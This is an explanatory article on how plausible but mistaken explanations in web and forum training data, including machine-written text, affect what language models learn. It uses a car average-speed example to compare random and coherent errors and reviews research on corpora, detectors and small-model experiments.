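# What language models learn from plausible but mistaken explanations in web training data

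## What is a mistaken rationale, and how does it reach a model?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on trillions of words, most of them from the web, adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until it predicts well what comes next. Much of that text explains something, including homework solutions, programming help and online debates about physics. Earlier models wrote a growing share of the text. A *rationale* is a written explanation that leads step by step from a question to an answer. A *mistaken rationale* reads well but contains a false step, premise or conclusion.

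Nobody seems to have trained a large model from scratch on real mistaken explanations from forums and measured the effects. The evidence on how mistaken rationales affect a model comes from very small models, larger models given some extra training on wrong examples, counts of what the training data contain, and studies of human readers. How widely a result applies depends a good deal on which of these it comes from.

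### Two ways to get a car's speed wrong

A car drives 60 km at 30 km/h and returns over the same road at 60 km/h. What is its average speed?

A car drives 60 km at 30 km/h and returns at 60 km/h. Someone on a forum might plausibly explain that the car covers the same distance at each speed, so both speeds count equally and the average is (30 + 60) / 2 = 45 km/h. The reply gives a reason and its arithmetic is correct, but the speeds don't count equally, because the car spends twice as long at the lower one. Average speed is total distance over total time. The trip out takes two hours and the trip back takes one, so the car covers 120 km in 3 hours, which is 40 km/h.

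Suppose another poster sets the problem up correctly but gets the division wrong, writing 120 / 3 = 30. This is a *random error*, a mistake that nobody could predict from the question. The next person to slip will probably get something else. The reply of 45 is a *coherent error*, which comes from one false rule applied consistently. For speeds *v* and *w* over equal distances, the rule gives (*v* + *w*) / 2, while the right answer is 2*vw* / (*v* + *w*). Its answer is too high whenever the speeds differ, and anyone who knows the rule can work out the wrong answer in advance. At 20 and 60 km/h, it gives 40 instead of 30. People who share a misconception therefore all give the same wrong number, which matters for a program trained to predict text.

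### What the training objective measures

Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *YuLan*, a technical report on a 12-billion-parameter model from Renmin University of China, write the probability that a model assigns to a whole text as a product: the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on. Training pushes this product up. In practice developers minimise its negative logarithm, averaged over the tokens, which is the form in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026):

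$$\ell(x,\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here *x* is a text of *T* tokens, θ stands for the model's parameters, and the term inside the logarithm is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next, given everything before it. A token assigned a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the sum, while one assigned a probability of one in a hundred adds 4.6. The formula gives the *next-token loss*, and training adjusts the parameters to make this loss small on average across the corpus.

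The formula has no term for whether the text is true. Suppose a corpus holds 100 replies to the car question, identical up to the final number, and 60 end in the wrong answer, 45, while 40 end in the correct answer, 40. A model that gives 45 a probability of *q* and 40 the rest has an average loss on that token of −0.6 log *q* − 0.4 log(1 − *q*). This is smallest at *q* = 0.6, which makes 45 the model's most probable answer. Suppose instead that the 60 wrong replies are slips, spread evenly over thirty different numbers. The best prediction then gives 40 a probability of 0.4 and each wrong number 0.02, so the most probable answer is correct even though most of the replies are wrong.

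Real corpora are messier than this. Replies differ in wording, the surrounding page contains hints about who is writing, and a correct rule, unlike a misconception, may help predict much other text, such as physics textbooks. But context can also favor a wrong answer. Once a reply has said that both speeds count equally, 45 is the best guess at the next number, so even a model that can compute the correct answer, 40, would lower its loss by predicting 45.

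### Pretraining, fine-tuning and chain of thought

*Pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, applies this loss to web-scale text. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, usually examples of instructions with good responses, and developers often follow it with training on human preferences. Zhu and colleagues, for example, pretrained their model on about 1.7 trillion tokens, then used 42 million instruction examples and 200,000 items of preference data. Pretraining a large model is so expensive that experimenters who want to study wrong reasoning mostly fine-tune an existing model or pretrain a tiny one.

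Current models also write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought* or trace, before they answer. To compute (7 − 4) × 7, for example, a model might write that 7 − 4 is 3, then that 3 × 7 is 21, then give 21 as the answer. A trace has the same form as a forum rationale, which is the main reason to suspect that such rationales might influence traces. A trace is *valid* if every step is correct and follows from the problem and the earlier steps. An invalid trace can still lead to the right answer if two errors cancel out, and a model can miscopy the result of a valid derivation.

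### How forum text enters a training corpus

The simplest route is for developers to download a forum and add it to the training data, though there is no standard proportion. Zhu and colleagues included Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and Zhihu, a Chinese counterpart, which together made up 26 billion tokens, or 1.5% of the corpus. Reddit made up a far larger share of the research corpus behind *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), which was used for models of up to 2.5 billion parameters. It supplied 7.16 billion of about 60 billion tokens, or 11.9%.

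Direct inclusion of forum posts may be becoming less common. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) tested the mixing ratios of two well-known earlier corpora, in which a third of the data came from supposedly high-quality sources such as Wikipedia, books and Stack Exchange, and the rest from a general web crawl. Adding those sources helped when the crawl was poorly filtered, but with the team's own, better-filtered crawl it lowered the average score on 22 tasks from 31.1 to 29.9. The test added the sources together, so it does not show the effect of the forum posts alone. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, lists no separate forum source for pretraining. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies 76.1% of the tokens.

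That archive also contains forum pages, though it is hard to say how many. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) automatically classified over 90 Common Crawl snapshots and found that homepages, news articles and blogs made up more than 65% of documents, while conversational text was sparse. Even a small share could be a lot of text, because the pool that Li and colleagues extracted from Common Crawl holds 240 trillion tokens, and 1% of that would exceed the entire corpus that Zhu and colleagues used. *Organize the Web* (2025) used a language model to sort crawled pages by format, but it does not count forums separately. It merged them with comment sections because the model had trouble telling the two apart.

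Forums also affect which other web pages get into training data. OpenWebText, an older corpus, is made up of pages whose links had at least three upvotes on Reddit. *Know thy corpus! Robust methods for digital curation of Web corpora* (2020) compared OpenWebText with a plain crawl of British sites and found that OpenWebText skewed towards argumentative writing, with more discussion forums, opinion columns and political blogs. More recently, Li and colleagues used high-scoring posts from the subreddit r/ExplainLikeImFive to train a quality classifier, a small model that scores web pages so that developers can keep only the highest-scoring ones.

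The newest route is through text that another model has rewritten. Between pretraining and fine-tuning, Olmo 3 went through a "midtraining" stage on 100 billion tokens of selected data, 5.9% of which came from a dataset called Reddit-to-Flashcards. The developers picked academically relevant subreddits and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite pairs of a post and a comment as multiple-choice questions. In a trial run, the cards raised the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by 3 points, so they help on average. But in our car example, a comment arguing for 45 could become a card with 45 marked as correct, unless the rewriting model detected the mistake. The card would not include the reply objecting to the comment.

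### Tracing a model's reasoning back to documents

Even at a few percent of the data, forum explanations might matter a lot for reasoning, or hardly at all. The best-known evidence that they matter comes from Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They asked which pretraining documents made a model more or less likely to write a given answer. The direct method would be to delete a document, retrain the model and compare, and nobody can afford that for millions of documents. *Influence functions* estimate the result without retraining:

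$$\mathcal{I}_f(x) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x,\theta)$$

The right-hand gradient describes how document *x* shifts the parameters during training. The left-hand gradient describes how *f*, here the loss on the model's answer, changes when the parameters change. *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and its inverse corrects for the parameters moving more easily in some directions than in others. The product estimates how *f* would change if the document counted slightly more in training. For a model with billions of parameters, *H* is far too large to compute, so the team used an approximation called EK-FAC.

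They applied this to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and to a sample of 5 million pretraining documents (2.5 billion tokens). Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions were simple ones on two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, and linear equations. Each model was given only the types of reasoning question that it answered correctly at least 80% of the time.

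The 500 most influential documents included the answer for 55% of factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. They almost never included the answer to a reasoning question. A document that influenced one slope question tended to influence other slope questions with different numbers. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 documents included some that showed how to calculate a slope, in code or in mathematics. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models pick up procedures and apply them to new numbers. If that is right, a mistaken procedure such as "average the two speeds" would transfer to new numbers just as easily as the correct one.

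Among the 50 documents that most raised the probability of the model's answers to reasoning questions, Stack Exchange appeared about 50 times as often as its share of the training data would predict for the smaller model, and 62 times for the larger. The pattern was nearly identical among the documents that most lowered that probability. Stack Exchange was also overrepresented for control questions that required no reasoning, such as asking for the slope of a line just after stating that the slope is 6. Its pages can therefore strongly raise or lower the probability of mathematical answers, but part of that influence may come from topic or layout. The evidence that procedures transfer is stronger, because the correlations between questions mostly vanished for the controls. The study did not separate correct posts from incorrect ones, and its method ignored both the fine-tuning data and the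 model's attention layers.

Later work gives more reasons to interpret influence scores carefully. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained small models with and without the sentences that carry a particular fact or grammatical pattern, then checked whether influence functions could find those sentences. The functions found them on average, but imprecisely. In the models trained on Wikipedia, for facts such as Paris being the capital of France, only 19% of the ten most influential sentences mentioned both names, and 66% mentioned just one. Similarly, a Stack Exchange page might score highly because it is full of the word "slope".

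*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) went further by actually deleting training data. Its models were small, with at most 152 million parameters, and trained on half web text and half synthetic arithmetic. Worked examples made up 2.1 to 2.6 times their normal share of both the most helpful and the most harmful data, much like Stack Exchange in the larger models, although here every example was correct. After removing the worked examples partway through training, the team found that the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after removing the same amount of random data. But the worked examples also shared the exact format of the test, which may explain some of the drop. Removing the same calculations written in ordinary prose, which is closer to how people write on forums, barely changed the score (about 144 out of 200). The other formats still taught the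 skill, so prose may still be useful, but this result counts against any claim that forum prose is indispensable.

*Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026) covers a 150-million-parameter model trained on varying mixtures of mathematical web pages and worked solutions. Its loss on school word problems was lowest with 20% worked solutions (1.608), and almost as low with 10% (1.613). A modest share of explicit reasoning can apparently provide most of the benefit, at least in a very small model. Presumably a modest share of bad reasoning could matter too, but that is a guess, since the experiment did not include any.

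### What could go wrong in the model

*Accuracy* is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. It is the easiest outcome to measure, and most experiments report it. Answering 45 and answering 30 both lower a model's accuracy, although only the model that answers 45 has learned a false rule.

*Faithfulness* is whether the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. Suppose the prompt contains a forum post arguing for 45, and the model answers 45 with a trace that never mentions the post. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) proposes removing the post, keeping everything else the same, and asking again several times. If the answers change to 40, the post influenced the original answer and the trace left that out. However, the test counts a post as having no influence if it only supports the answer the model would have given anyway. Faithfulness is also separate from validity.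 If a model averages the two speeds and writes that it did, its trace is faithful even though the reasoning is wrong.

*Calibration* is the agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right. About 80% of the answers a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence are correct. The imaginary corpus of 100 replies shows how calibration can fail. A model that assigns a 60% probability to the answer 45 matches the forum's opinion exactly, but 45 is wrong.

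A *persuasive error* is a wrong answer whose explanation leads readers to accept it. Measuring it requires people, or at least a stand-in for them, because it depends on what readers notice. Anyone who checks 120 / 3 = 30 will quickly see the mistake, but checking (30 + 60) / 2 = 45 won't reveal an error because the arithmetic is correct. The reader has to question the premise to see the problem.

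## How many forum explanations are wrong, and how many are machine-written?

Counting the wrong explanations on a forum requires people who can recognise them. The annotators in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021), mostly computer science graduate students, judged answers to questions from r/ExplainLikeImFive on subjects including history and biology. They took about two minutes per pair of answers and often didn't know the subject well enough to judge whether an answer was correct, even with access to Wikipedia. *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering* (2024) instead used annotators who had studied the subject, three for each of seven fields, to mark the faulty passages in answers to 698 questions. But specialists don't always agree. In *Social Media and Dermatology During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, board-certified dermatologists who reviewed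 300 Reddit posts from people asking about their skin agreed on the diagnosis only 52.3% of the time.

### Wrong answers written by people

Health advice is easier to check than most advice because doctors have reference works. Farrell (2018), in *Accuracy of online discussion forums on common childhood ailments*, collected six months of questions about children's health from two parenting forums and compared the advice in the replies with four medical references. The references supported 54.1% of the advice on BabyCenter and wholly or partly contradicted 16.2%. For WhattoExpect, the figures were 47.2% and 6.3%. The references had no evidence either way on about a quarter of the advice, much of it about natural remedies. Among the advice they either supported or contradicted, the error rates were about 23% on BabyCenter and 12% on WhattoExpect.

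The samples were small (74 pieces of advice on BabyCenter, 337 on WhattoExpect), and Farrell, a librarian, coded all of it alone. An earlier study that Farrell cites found a similar rate on a diabetes forum for retired people, where 9% of the advice was inaccurate or potentially misleading.

Cole, Watkins and Kleine (2016), in *Health Advice from Internet Discussion Forums*, had 17 people, eight of them doctors, rate 25 threads from Reddit, Mumsnet and the health site Patient. Of 78 complete ratings, 25 fell in the best band and only three in the worst. But these ratings cover whole threads, and a thread can score well despite a wrong reply if someone else corrects it. The doctors also disagreed. On a scale from 5 (best) to 25 (worst), a thread about exposing a five-month-old to chickenpox got 10 from one doctor and 23 from another.

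The best-known figures for programming come from *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019). The team searched comments for words such as "deprecated" and "outdated", and collected 52,177 answers that readers had apparently flagged as obsolete. In 58.4% of cases the comment appeared within 24 hours of the answer, so the answer was probably out of date from the start. Users updated only 20.5% of the obsolete answers.

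Both figures are percentages of flagged answers, which made up roughly one in 440 of the 23 million or so answers on Stack Overflow at the time. The true share of obsolete answers is surely higher, since the search missed any that nobody complained about in the words it searched for. However, the team checked 669 of the flagged answers by hand and found that a quarter were not obsolete. Some obsolete answers also still work on older versions of the software, so they aren't mistaken explanations. More worryingly, the person asking had accepted 44.1% of the flagged answers as the best.

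None of these studies covers mathematics or physics, where mistakes like averaging the two speeds would be found. They also don't distinguish a wrong conclusion from a bad argument for a right one. One in ten is a reasonable guess for the share of health advice that contradicts the evidence, but there is no good reason to apply that figure to other subjects.

### How a detector recognises machine-written text

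Hardly anyone labels machine-written posts, so researchers who want to count them depend on detectors. One kind measures how predictable a text is. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, used a detector called Fast-DetectGPT, which computes

$$d(x)=\frac{\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_{t+1}\mid x_{\le t})-\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{v}\left[\log p_\theta(v\mid x_{\le t})\right]}{\sqrt{\sum_t \mathrm{Var}_{v}\left[\log p_\theta(v\mid x_{\le t})\right]}}$$

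The first sum adds up the log-probabilities a language model assigns to the text's tokens, the same quantities used in the next-token loss. The second adds up the log-probabilities the model would get on average if it had picked each token *v* itself. The denominator scales the difference by how much it would vary by chance. People choose surprising words more often than models do, so machine-written text tends to score higher.

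Another kind of detector is a classifier that learns habits of wording from examples of human and machine writing. Some of these habits are obvious. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports that "notably" appears 27 times as often in model-edited text as in human text.

Every detector makes mistakes, and false positives matter most where machine-written text is rare. Suppose a fraction *m* of texts is machine-written, and the detector catches a fraction *s* of those but also flags a fraction *f* of human texts. It then flags a share *r* = *sm* + *f*(1 − *m*) of all texts, which gives

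$$m = \frac{r-f}{s-f}$$

Suppose a detector catches all machine-written text and wrongly flags 1% of human text. If it flags 10% of pages, about 9% of all pages are machine-written. If it flags 2%, only about 1% are, and people wrote about half of the flagged pages.

### How much of the web is machine-written?

The largest survey is the Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026). It took 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026, 490,000 in all. An open classifier made by the company Pangram flagged 10% of the July 2026 pages.

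In the 2026 samples, the classifier flagged 9.4% of .com pages and 4.6% of .org pages as machine-written, but only about 1% of .edu and .gov pages. The .edu and .gov figures are uncertain because so few pages were flagged, about 16 out of 1,571 and 5 out of 669. They are also close to the classifier's false-positive rate. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when there was little machine-written text to find, it flagged about 1% of .com pages and around 0.5% of .edu pages.

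Pew Research Center also ran 62,370 pages through Pangram's commercial detector, and the two detectors agreed on 96% of them. Because most pages are human-written, two detectors flagging pages at random, at the same rates, would have agreed on about 90%. However, the detectors flagged similar total numbers of pages, and the survey is about those totals.

In the July 2026 sample, 35% of pages published since ChatGPT's release were machine-written. Only 10–15% of pages carry a publication date that a program can read, so this figure comes from at most 1,500 pages, and sites that date their pages may not be typical.

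Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, also arrived at about 35%, for websites newly published by mid-2025. They sampled pages from the Internet Archive for each month from August 2022 to May 2025 and tested the longest paragraph in each page's earliest archived copy, dropping pages where that paragraph was under 100 words. They chose Pangram's commercial detector after comparing it with three others. It made no mistakes on texts of more than 50 words, but they tested only 20 machine-written and 20 human texts at each length. Better evidence for its accuracy is that it flagged almost nothing from before ChatGPT's release.

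The match between the two surveys' figures is weaker evidence than it looks. Both used detectors from the same company, which may make the same errors, and they measured different kinds of page a year apart. Both also count text that a person wrote and a model edited. Pew's survey counted any page that its classifier scored at 0.2 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1, while *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint* treats scores between 0.16 and 0.63 as edited text. If someone who believed that the car averaged 45 km/h had a chatbot tidy up the explanation, the page could count as AI-written even though a person made the mistake.

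The 10% figure is more relevant to a model trained on Common Crawl, because a crawl includes old pages as well as new ones. The figure describes the crawl before developers filter it.

### How much of it is on forums?

Forums differ much more than these averages suggest. In *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a detector on text from 12 models and applied it to 1.17 million articles on the blogging site Medium, 245,000 answers on Quora and 982,000 comments on Reddit. The last column of the table gives the result of the formula above, assuming that the detector caught all machine-written text.

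| Platform | Flagged, early 2022 | Flagged, latest month | False-positive rate | Latest month, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 1.8% | 37.0% (October 2024) | 1.8% | 35.9% |
| Quora | 2.1% | 19.8% (autumn 2024) | 1.4% | 18.7% |
| Reddit | 1.3% | 2.5% (July 2024) | 1.7% | 0.8% |

Quora's share peaked at 39% in August 2023 and then fell by half. Sun and colleagues suggest that the launch of Quora's own chatbot platform, Poe, caused the surge and that users then lost interest. Their abstract gives only the peak, so quoting it as the 2024 level overstates the share by a factor of two. Most of the flagged Reddit comments could be false positives.

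Stack Exchange looks more like Reddit than Quora, at least early on. Ma, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities*, ran a detector over 230,000 answers from across the network, and it rated 3.6% of them more than 90% likely to be machine-written. In the 18 communities that banned such answers, the rate dropped sharply after the ban, while elsewhere it rose slightly. The 3.6% figure is weak evidence about the network today, because the data end in April 2023, little more than four months after ChatGPT's release, and the detector was designed for ChatGPT and its predecessors.

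Stack Overflow, the programming site in that network, banned AI-generated answers within a week of ChatGPT's release, but some still got through. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SOGPTSpotter*, built a detector for the site, and moderators removed 47 posts that it had flagged. One of their examples of a ChatGPT answer gives three numbered steps for undoing a change in the version-control program Git, but the command it recommends, `git delete commit`, does not exist.

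Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, looked at who on Stack Overflow might be posting machine-written answers. They had GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, answer 54,575 of the site's questions and measured how similar users' answers were to the model's. Similarity rose as soon as ChatGPT came out among users who had previously mostly asked questions, but barely changed among those who had mostly answered them. The first group also began to post more answers, and the share of their answers that other askers accepted fell by about 2 percentage points. This is consistent with less expert users pasting in answers they couldn't check, although askers may also have come to prefer established contributors. The similarity measure can't be used to determine what share of answers a machine wrote, and the data stop in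 November 2023.

The share of Reddit comments that are machine-written varies by community. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), which counted only high-confidence detections, found that it peaked at 6.3% in r/askscience, in July 2023, and at 1.3% in r/politics. These are peak months for the communities with the highest shares in their categories, so a typical month would be lower.

Ibrahim and Zaki compared the growth of machine-written text in communities that people visit for information, such as r/legaladvice and r/learnpython, with its growth in hobby communities such as r/knitting. Between 2021–22 and 2024–25, the machine-written share of posts, which are mostly questions, rose 2–3 percentage points more in the informational communities. They found no faster rise in comments, which contain the answers. Their best estimate was that the machine-written share of comments fell by half a percentage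 point relative to the hobby communities, with a margin of roughly 3 points either way.

This does not necessarily mean that people still write the answers. The comparison would miss a rise that affected both groups equally, and the detectors performed badly on comments. When Ibrahim and Zaki tested Fast-DetectGPT on replies by newer models, it rated a reply by DeepSeek-V3 or GLM-5.2 as more likely to be machine-written than a human one less than 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A second detector, Binoculars, could recognise replies by GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 but was still too weak on those by DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5.2.

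The result also leaves out r/explainlikeimfive and r/askscience, the communities that matter most here, which Ibrahim and Zaki put in a separate group of six "curiosity" communities. In that group, the estimated machine-written share of comments rose between 1.6 and 5.9 points more than in the hobby communities, depending on the detector and how they calibrated it. This estimate is rough because the group has only six communities, but it is in the opposite direction.

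### Has machine-written text made the web less accurate?

Most of the US adults whom Dolezal and colleagues surveyed thought machine-written text was making the web less accurate. To test this, the team used GPT-4o-mini to extract up to five checkable claims from each website, and 50 people recruited online looked for evidence for or against them. If the belief were right, months with more machine-written text should have had a higher share of refuted claims. The correlation was slightly negative (ρ = −0.19) and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.27).

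This is evidence against a large rise in false statements, but the test was too small to detect a moderate one. Each person checked five articles, for a total of at most 1,250 checks over nearly three years, or fewer than 40 a month. If 10% of claims on human-written sites were false, and 20% on machine-written ones, the overall error rate would have risen by only 3.5 points as the machine-written share grew from zero to 35%. With 40 claims a month, chance alone typically moves the monthly rate by about 5 points. On these assumptions, the test would have found a significant correlation only about one time in five.

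It also looked only for false statements of fact. The prompt asked for specific claims, such as statistics, dates and names, and a forum reply that averages the car's two speeds may contain none that a fact-checker would refute. The labelling instructions in *AutoData* (2026), a work on selecting pretraining data, put invalid reasoning from correct facts under a separate heading from factual errors. Dolezal and colleagues had no heading for invalid reasoning, so their result doesn't show whether explanations have become less sound.

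They did find that the average similarity in meaning between two machine-written sites was 33% higher than between two human-written ones. If the machine-written sites also make similar mistakes, more of those mistakes will be coherent errors, which a model learns more easily than scattered slips. That remains a conjecture, because the measure compared what the pages were about, not what they got wrong.

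## When right and wrong explanations conflict, which does a model learn?

If one forum reply gets a car's average speed right and another gets it wrong, the next-token loss does not directly reward a model for favouring either. Yet models trained on contradictory text often favour the correct answer. Krestnikov (2026) investigated when this happens in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, training small models from scratch on mathematics in which half the solutions were wrong. Whether a model favoured correct answers depended mostly on whether it could predict the mistakes.

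### One right and one wrong solution to every problem

The main corpus contains 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each appears twice with step-by-step working, once solved correctly and once with an error. In one version of the corpus, the errors are random. For example, the correct working for 3(2*x* + 5) − 4*x* goes through 6*x* + 15 − 4*x* to 2*x* + 15, while the wrong one might end in 2*x* + 11. In the other version, every wrong solution to a given type of problem follows the same false rule, such as *a*(*b* + *c*) = *ab* + *c*. Right and wrong solutions are equally common and look alike, so neither frequency nor style would lead a model to favour one over the other.

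The usual way to test such a model is to compare the probability it assigns to the correct solution with the probability it assigns to the wrong one. This comparison favors the correct solution. Suppose ten different slips are possible on a problem, and the model has not memorized which of them the corpus contained. If it reproduces the corpus's frequencies of correct and wrong solutions, it gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each slip 0.05. The correct solution is then ten times as probable as the slip from the corpus and would win every such comparison, even though the ten slips together are as probable as the correct solution.

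Krestnikov instead adds up the probabilities of all the errors that the program generating the corpus could have produced for that problem, 12 on average. The *aggregate share* is

$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

In the example this is 0.5 / (0.5 + 10 × 0.05), or 50%. A model that only copies frequencies always scores 50%, because half the solutions it trained on were correct. How it divides the other half among the possible errors doesn't affect the score. A score above 50% means the model favours the correct solution more than its frequency justifies.

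### Random errors lose some ground, and coherent errors mostly don't

The table shows the results for four model sizes. The pairwise column gives the percentage of problems on which the correct solution got a higher probability than the one error in the corpus. The last column covers only problems where the right and wrong solutions were equally long, because shorter text tends to get a higher probability.

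| Parameters | Random errors, aggregate share | Random errors, pairwise test | Coherent errors, aggregate share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 49.3% |

When the errors are random, an 86-million-parameter model gives the correct solution 59.0% of the probability, a modest preference with odds of about 1.4 to 1. When the errors are coherent, models of every size show no preference. Training on a corpus in which half the solutions are correct and half "average the two speeds" would presumably lead such a model to give 40 and 45 about equal probability.

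The smaller models' low scores don't show that they prefer errors, because a very small model is bad at mathematics and spreads probability over answers that never appeared in training. Krestnikov checked this by training models on a related arithmetic corpus with no errors. The largest model gave the correct solution 99.7% of the probability, while the smallest gave it 64.1%. On another corpus, where each problem came with either a right or a wrong solution, the preference for correct solutions over random errors appeared at 12 million parameters (57.6%) and reached 59.4% at 86 million. Two corpora therefore support the figure of about 59%, but the model size at which the preference starts is unclear.

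When the 86-million-parameter models had to write out solutions, those trained with random errors solved 52.8% of 500 test problems, and those trained with coherent errors solved 35.5%. The gap was widest for factoring (70.4% against 38.3%), and neither group solved any multi-step arithmetic problems. The overall gap is larger than the difference in aggregate share because the models always wrote the most probable next token. A correct answer can be the most probable simply because the wrong ones split the rest of the probability, as with the sixty scattered slips in the imaginary corpus of replies. This hardly matters to a user, who gets the right answer either way, but it does matter for claims that training detects the truth.

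### The claims that Krestnikov withdrew

The paper's title refers to the idea that a model favours whatever is easiest to compress. A consistent rule takes little space to store, whereas a model has to memorise unrelated errors one by one. If compression explained the results, the model should favour the truth more strongly when the false rule is more complicated.

The first version of the paper reported evidence for this. With one false rule per type of problem, the correct solution won 47% of pairwise comparisons. With two false rules, chosen at random for each problem, it won 79%. But the correct solution's aggregate share of the probability barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. The models had only split the same total probability of a wrong answer between two wrong answers, which appeared as a preference for truth in the pairwise test.

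A second experiment used a single false rule for multiplication that added an offset to the product, and varied how many offsets the rule contained. In a model with 86 million parameters, increasing the number of offsets from 1 to 64 raised the correct solution's share from 55.6% to 71.8% when it was compared with the error in the corpus. Its share fell from 55.6% to 51.3% when it was compared with all the errors the rule could have produced.

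Krestnikov therefore withdrew the claim that the preference for truth grows with the complexity of the false rule. The paper also drops its first version's claims that models actively favour coherent errors and that models of every size show a preference against random errors. The apparent preference for coherent errors turned out to be an effect of their shorter length. Compression remains in the title as the motivation, but the experiments don't establish it as the mechanism.

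The multiplication rule with only one offset is an exception. It is a coherent error, but the models still favoured the correct solution over it, by 55.6% at the largest size and 62.6% at the smallest. The rule corrupts only the first multiplication and leaves the rest of the working correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the difference. This exception makes it harder to predict what would happen with the car, because averaging the speeds is also a single false step in otherwise correct working.

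### Errors that the model can predict

In a cleaner experiment, Krestnikov kept the lists of possible wrong answers fixed, with about 17 in each, and changed only the method of choosing from them. In one corpus the choice was random. In another, the last digit of a number in the problem determined which of ten offsets the wrong solution added, a pattern that a model can learn. Krestnikov trained larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, and tested them on problems that weren't in the training data.

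The correct solution's share was between 54.5% and 56.8% at all five sizes when the errors were unpredictable, and within a point of 50% when they followed a single coherent rule. It fell to between 43.1% and 44.7% when the model could predict the errors from one digit. It was just under 50% when predicting them required adding two or three digits, which is harder to learn.

These results don't establish that models favor predictable errors over the truth. In the model with 474 million parameters, the correct solution still had 65% of the probability when compared with only the predicted error. Together, the two figures imply that roughly 43% of the probability went to the correct solution, 23% to the predicted error, and 33% to the other wrong answers on the list. A model that had learned the pattern perfectly and copied frequencies would have split the probability evenly between the correct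 solution and the predicted error. The low share might therefore mean that the models learned the correct arithmetic less well, not that they favor predictable errors, and the data that Krestnikov saved aren't enough to tell which.

All of these models are small. The 3.08-billion-parameter runs used two random seeds each and stopped before the equivalent of half a pass through the data. Architecture may also matter, since a 413-million-parameter model of an older design scored 51.2% against unpredictable errors, while a newer design of nearly the same size scored 56.8%. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models.

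### When most explanations share the mistake

Forums rarely contain equal numbers of right and wrong explanations. When 60% of the solutions in the corpus followed a false rule, a 3.5-million-parameter model was shown pairs of one correct and one false solution, and gave the false one the higher probability in 72% of them. At 80% false, the figure rose to 90%. The pairwise test is fair because each problem has only one possible wrong solution.

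Models learned random errors much less well. Krestnikov also trained 86-million-parameter models on a corpus with four different random errors for every correct solution. A model that copied these frequencies would give the correct solution 20% of the probability, but the trained models gave it 36%. So if four out of five replies about the car were wrong, but in different ways, 40 would probably still be the model's most likely answer.

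In these corpora, nothing outside a problem contradicts the false rule, whereas on the web a physics textbook might. The same is true of Krestnikov's test on Wikipedia paragraphs, half of which were altered so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". The models chose the original in 46–49% of pairs, so they didn't filter out this consistent falsehood either. But when Krestnikov added checks that tied the problems with coherent errors to other areas of mathematics, the models chose the correct solution in 61–71% of pairs instead of 47–51%. There is no aggregate share for this experiment, so the pairwise test may exaggerate the gain. Still, the result is some evidence that models are less likely to favor a misconception when it has to fit with other things they are learning.

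The evidence on frequency is less direct for models trained on ordinary web text. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compared how often facts appear in a pretraining corpus with how reliably the model recalls them, and found that frequency strongly predicts recall from early in training. The paper covers true facts, but frequency should improve recall of common falsehoods too.

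*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is the best-known demonstration that language models learn popular misconceptions. It tests models on 817 questions written to elicit them. The paper defines an *imitative falsehood* as a false answer that is likely under the model's training data, as opposed to a mistake that better learning would remove. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 was truthful on 58% of the questions at best, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models generally did worse. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 gave a true answer about glass, while the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck.

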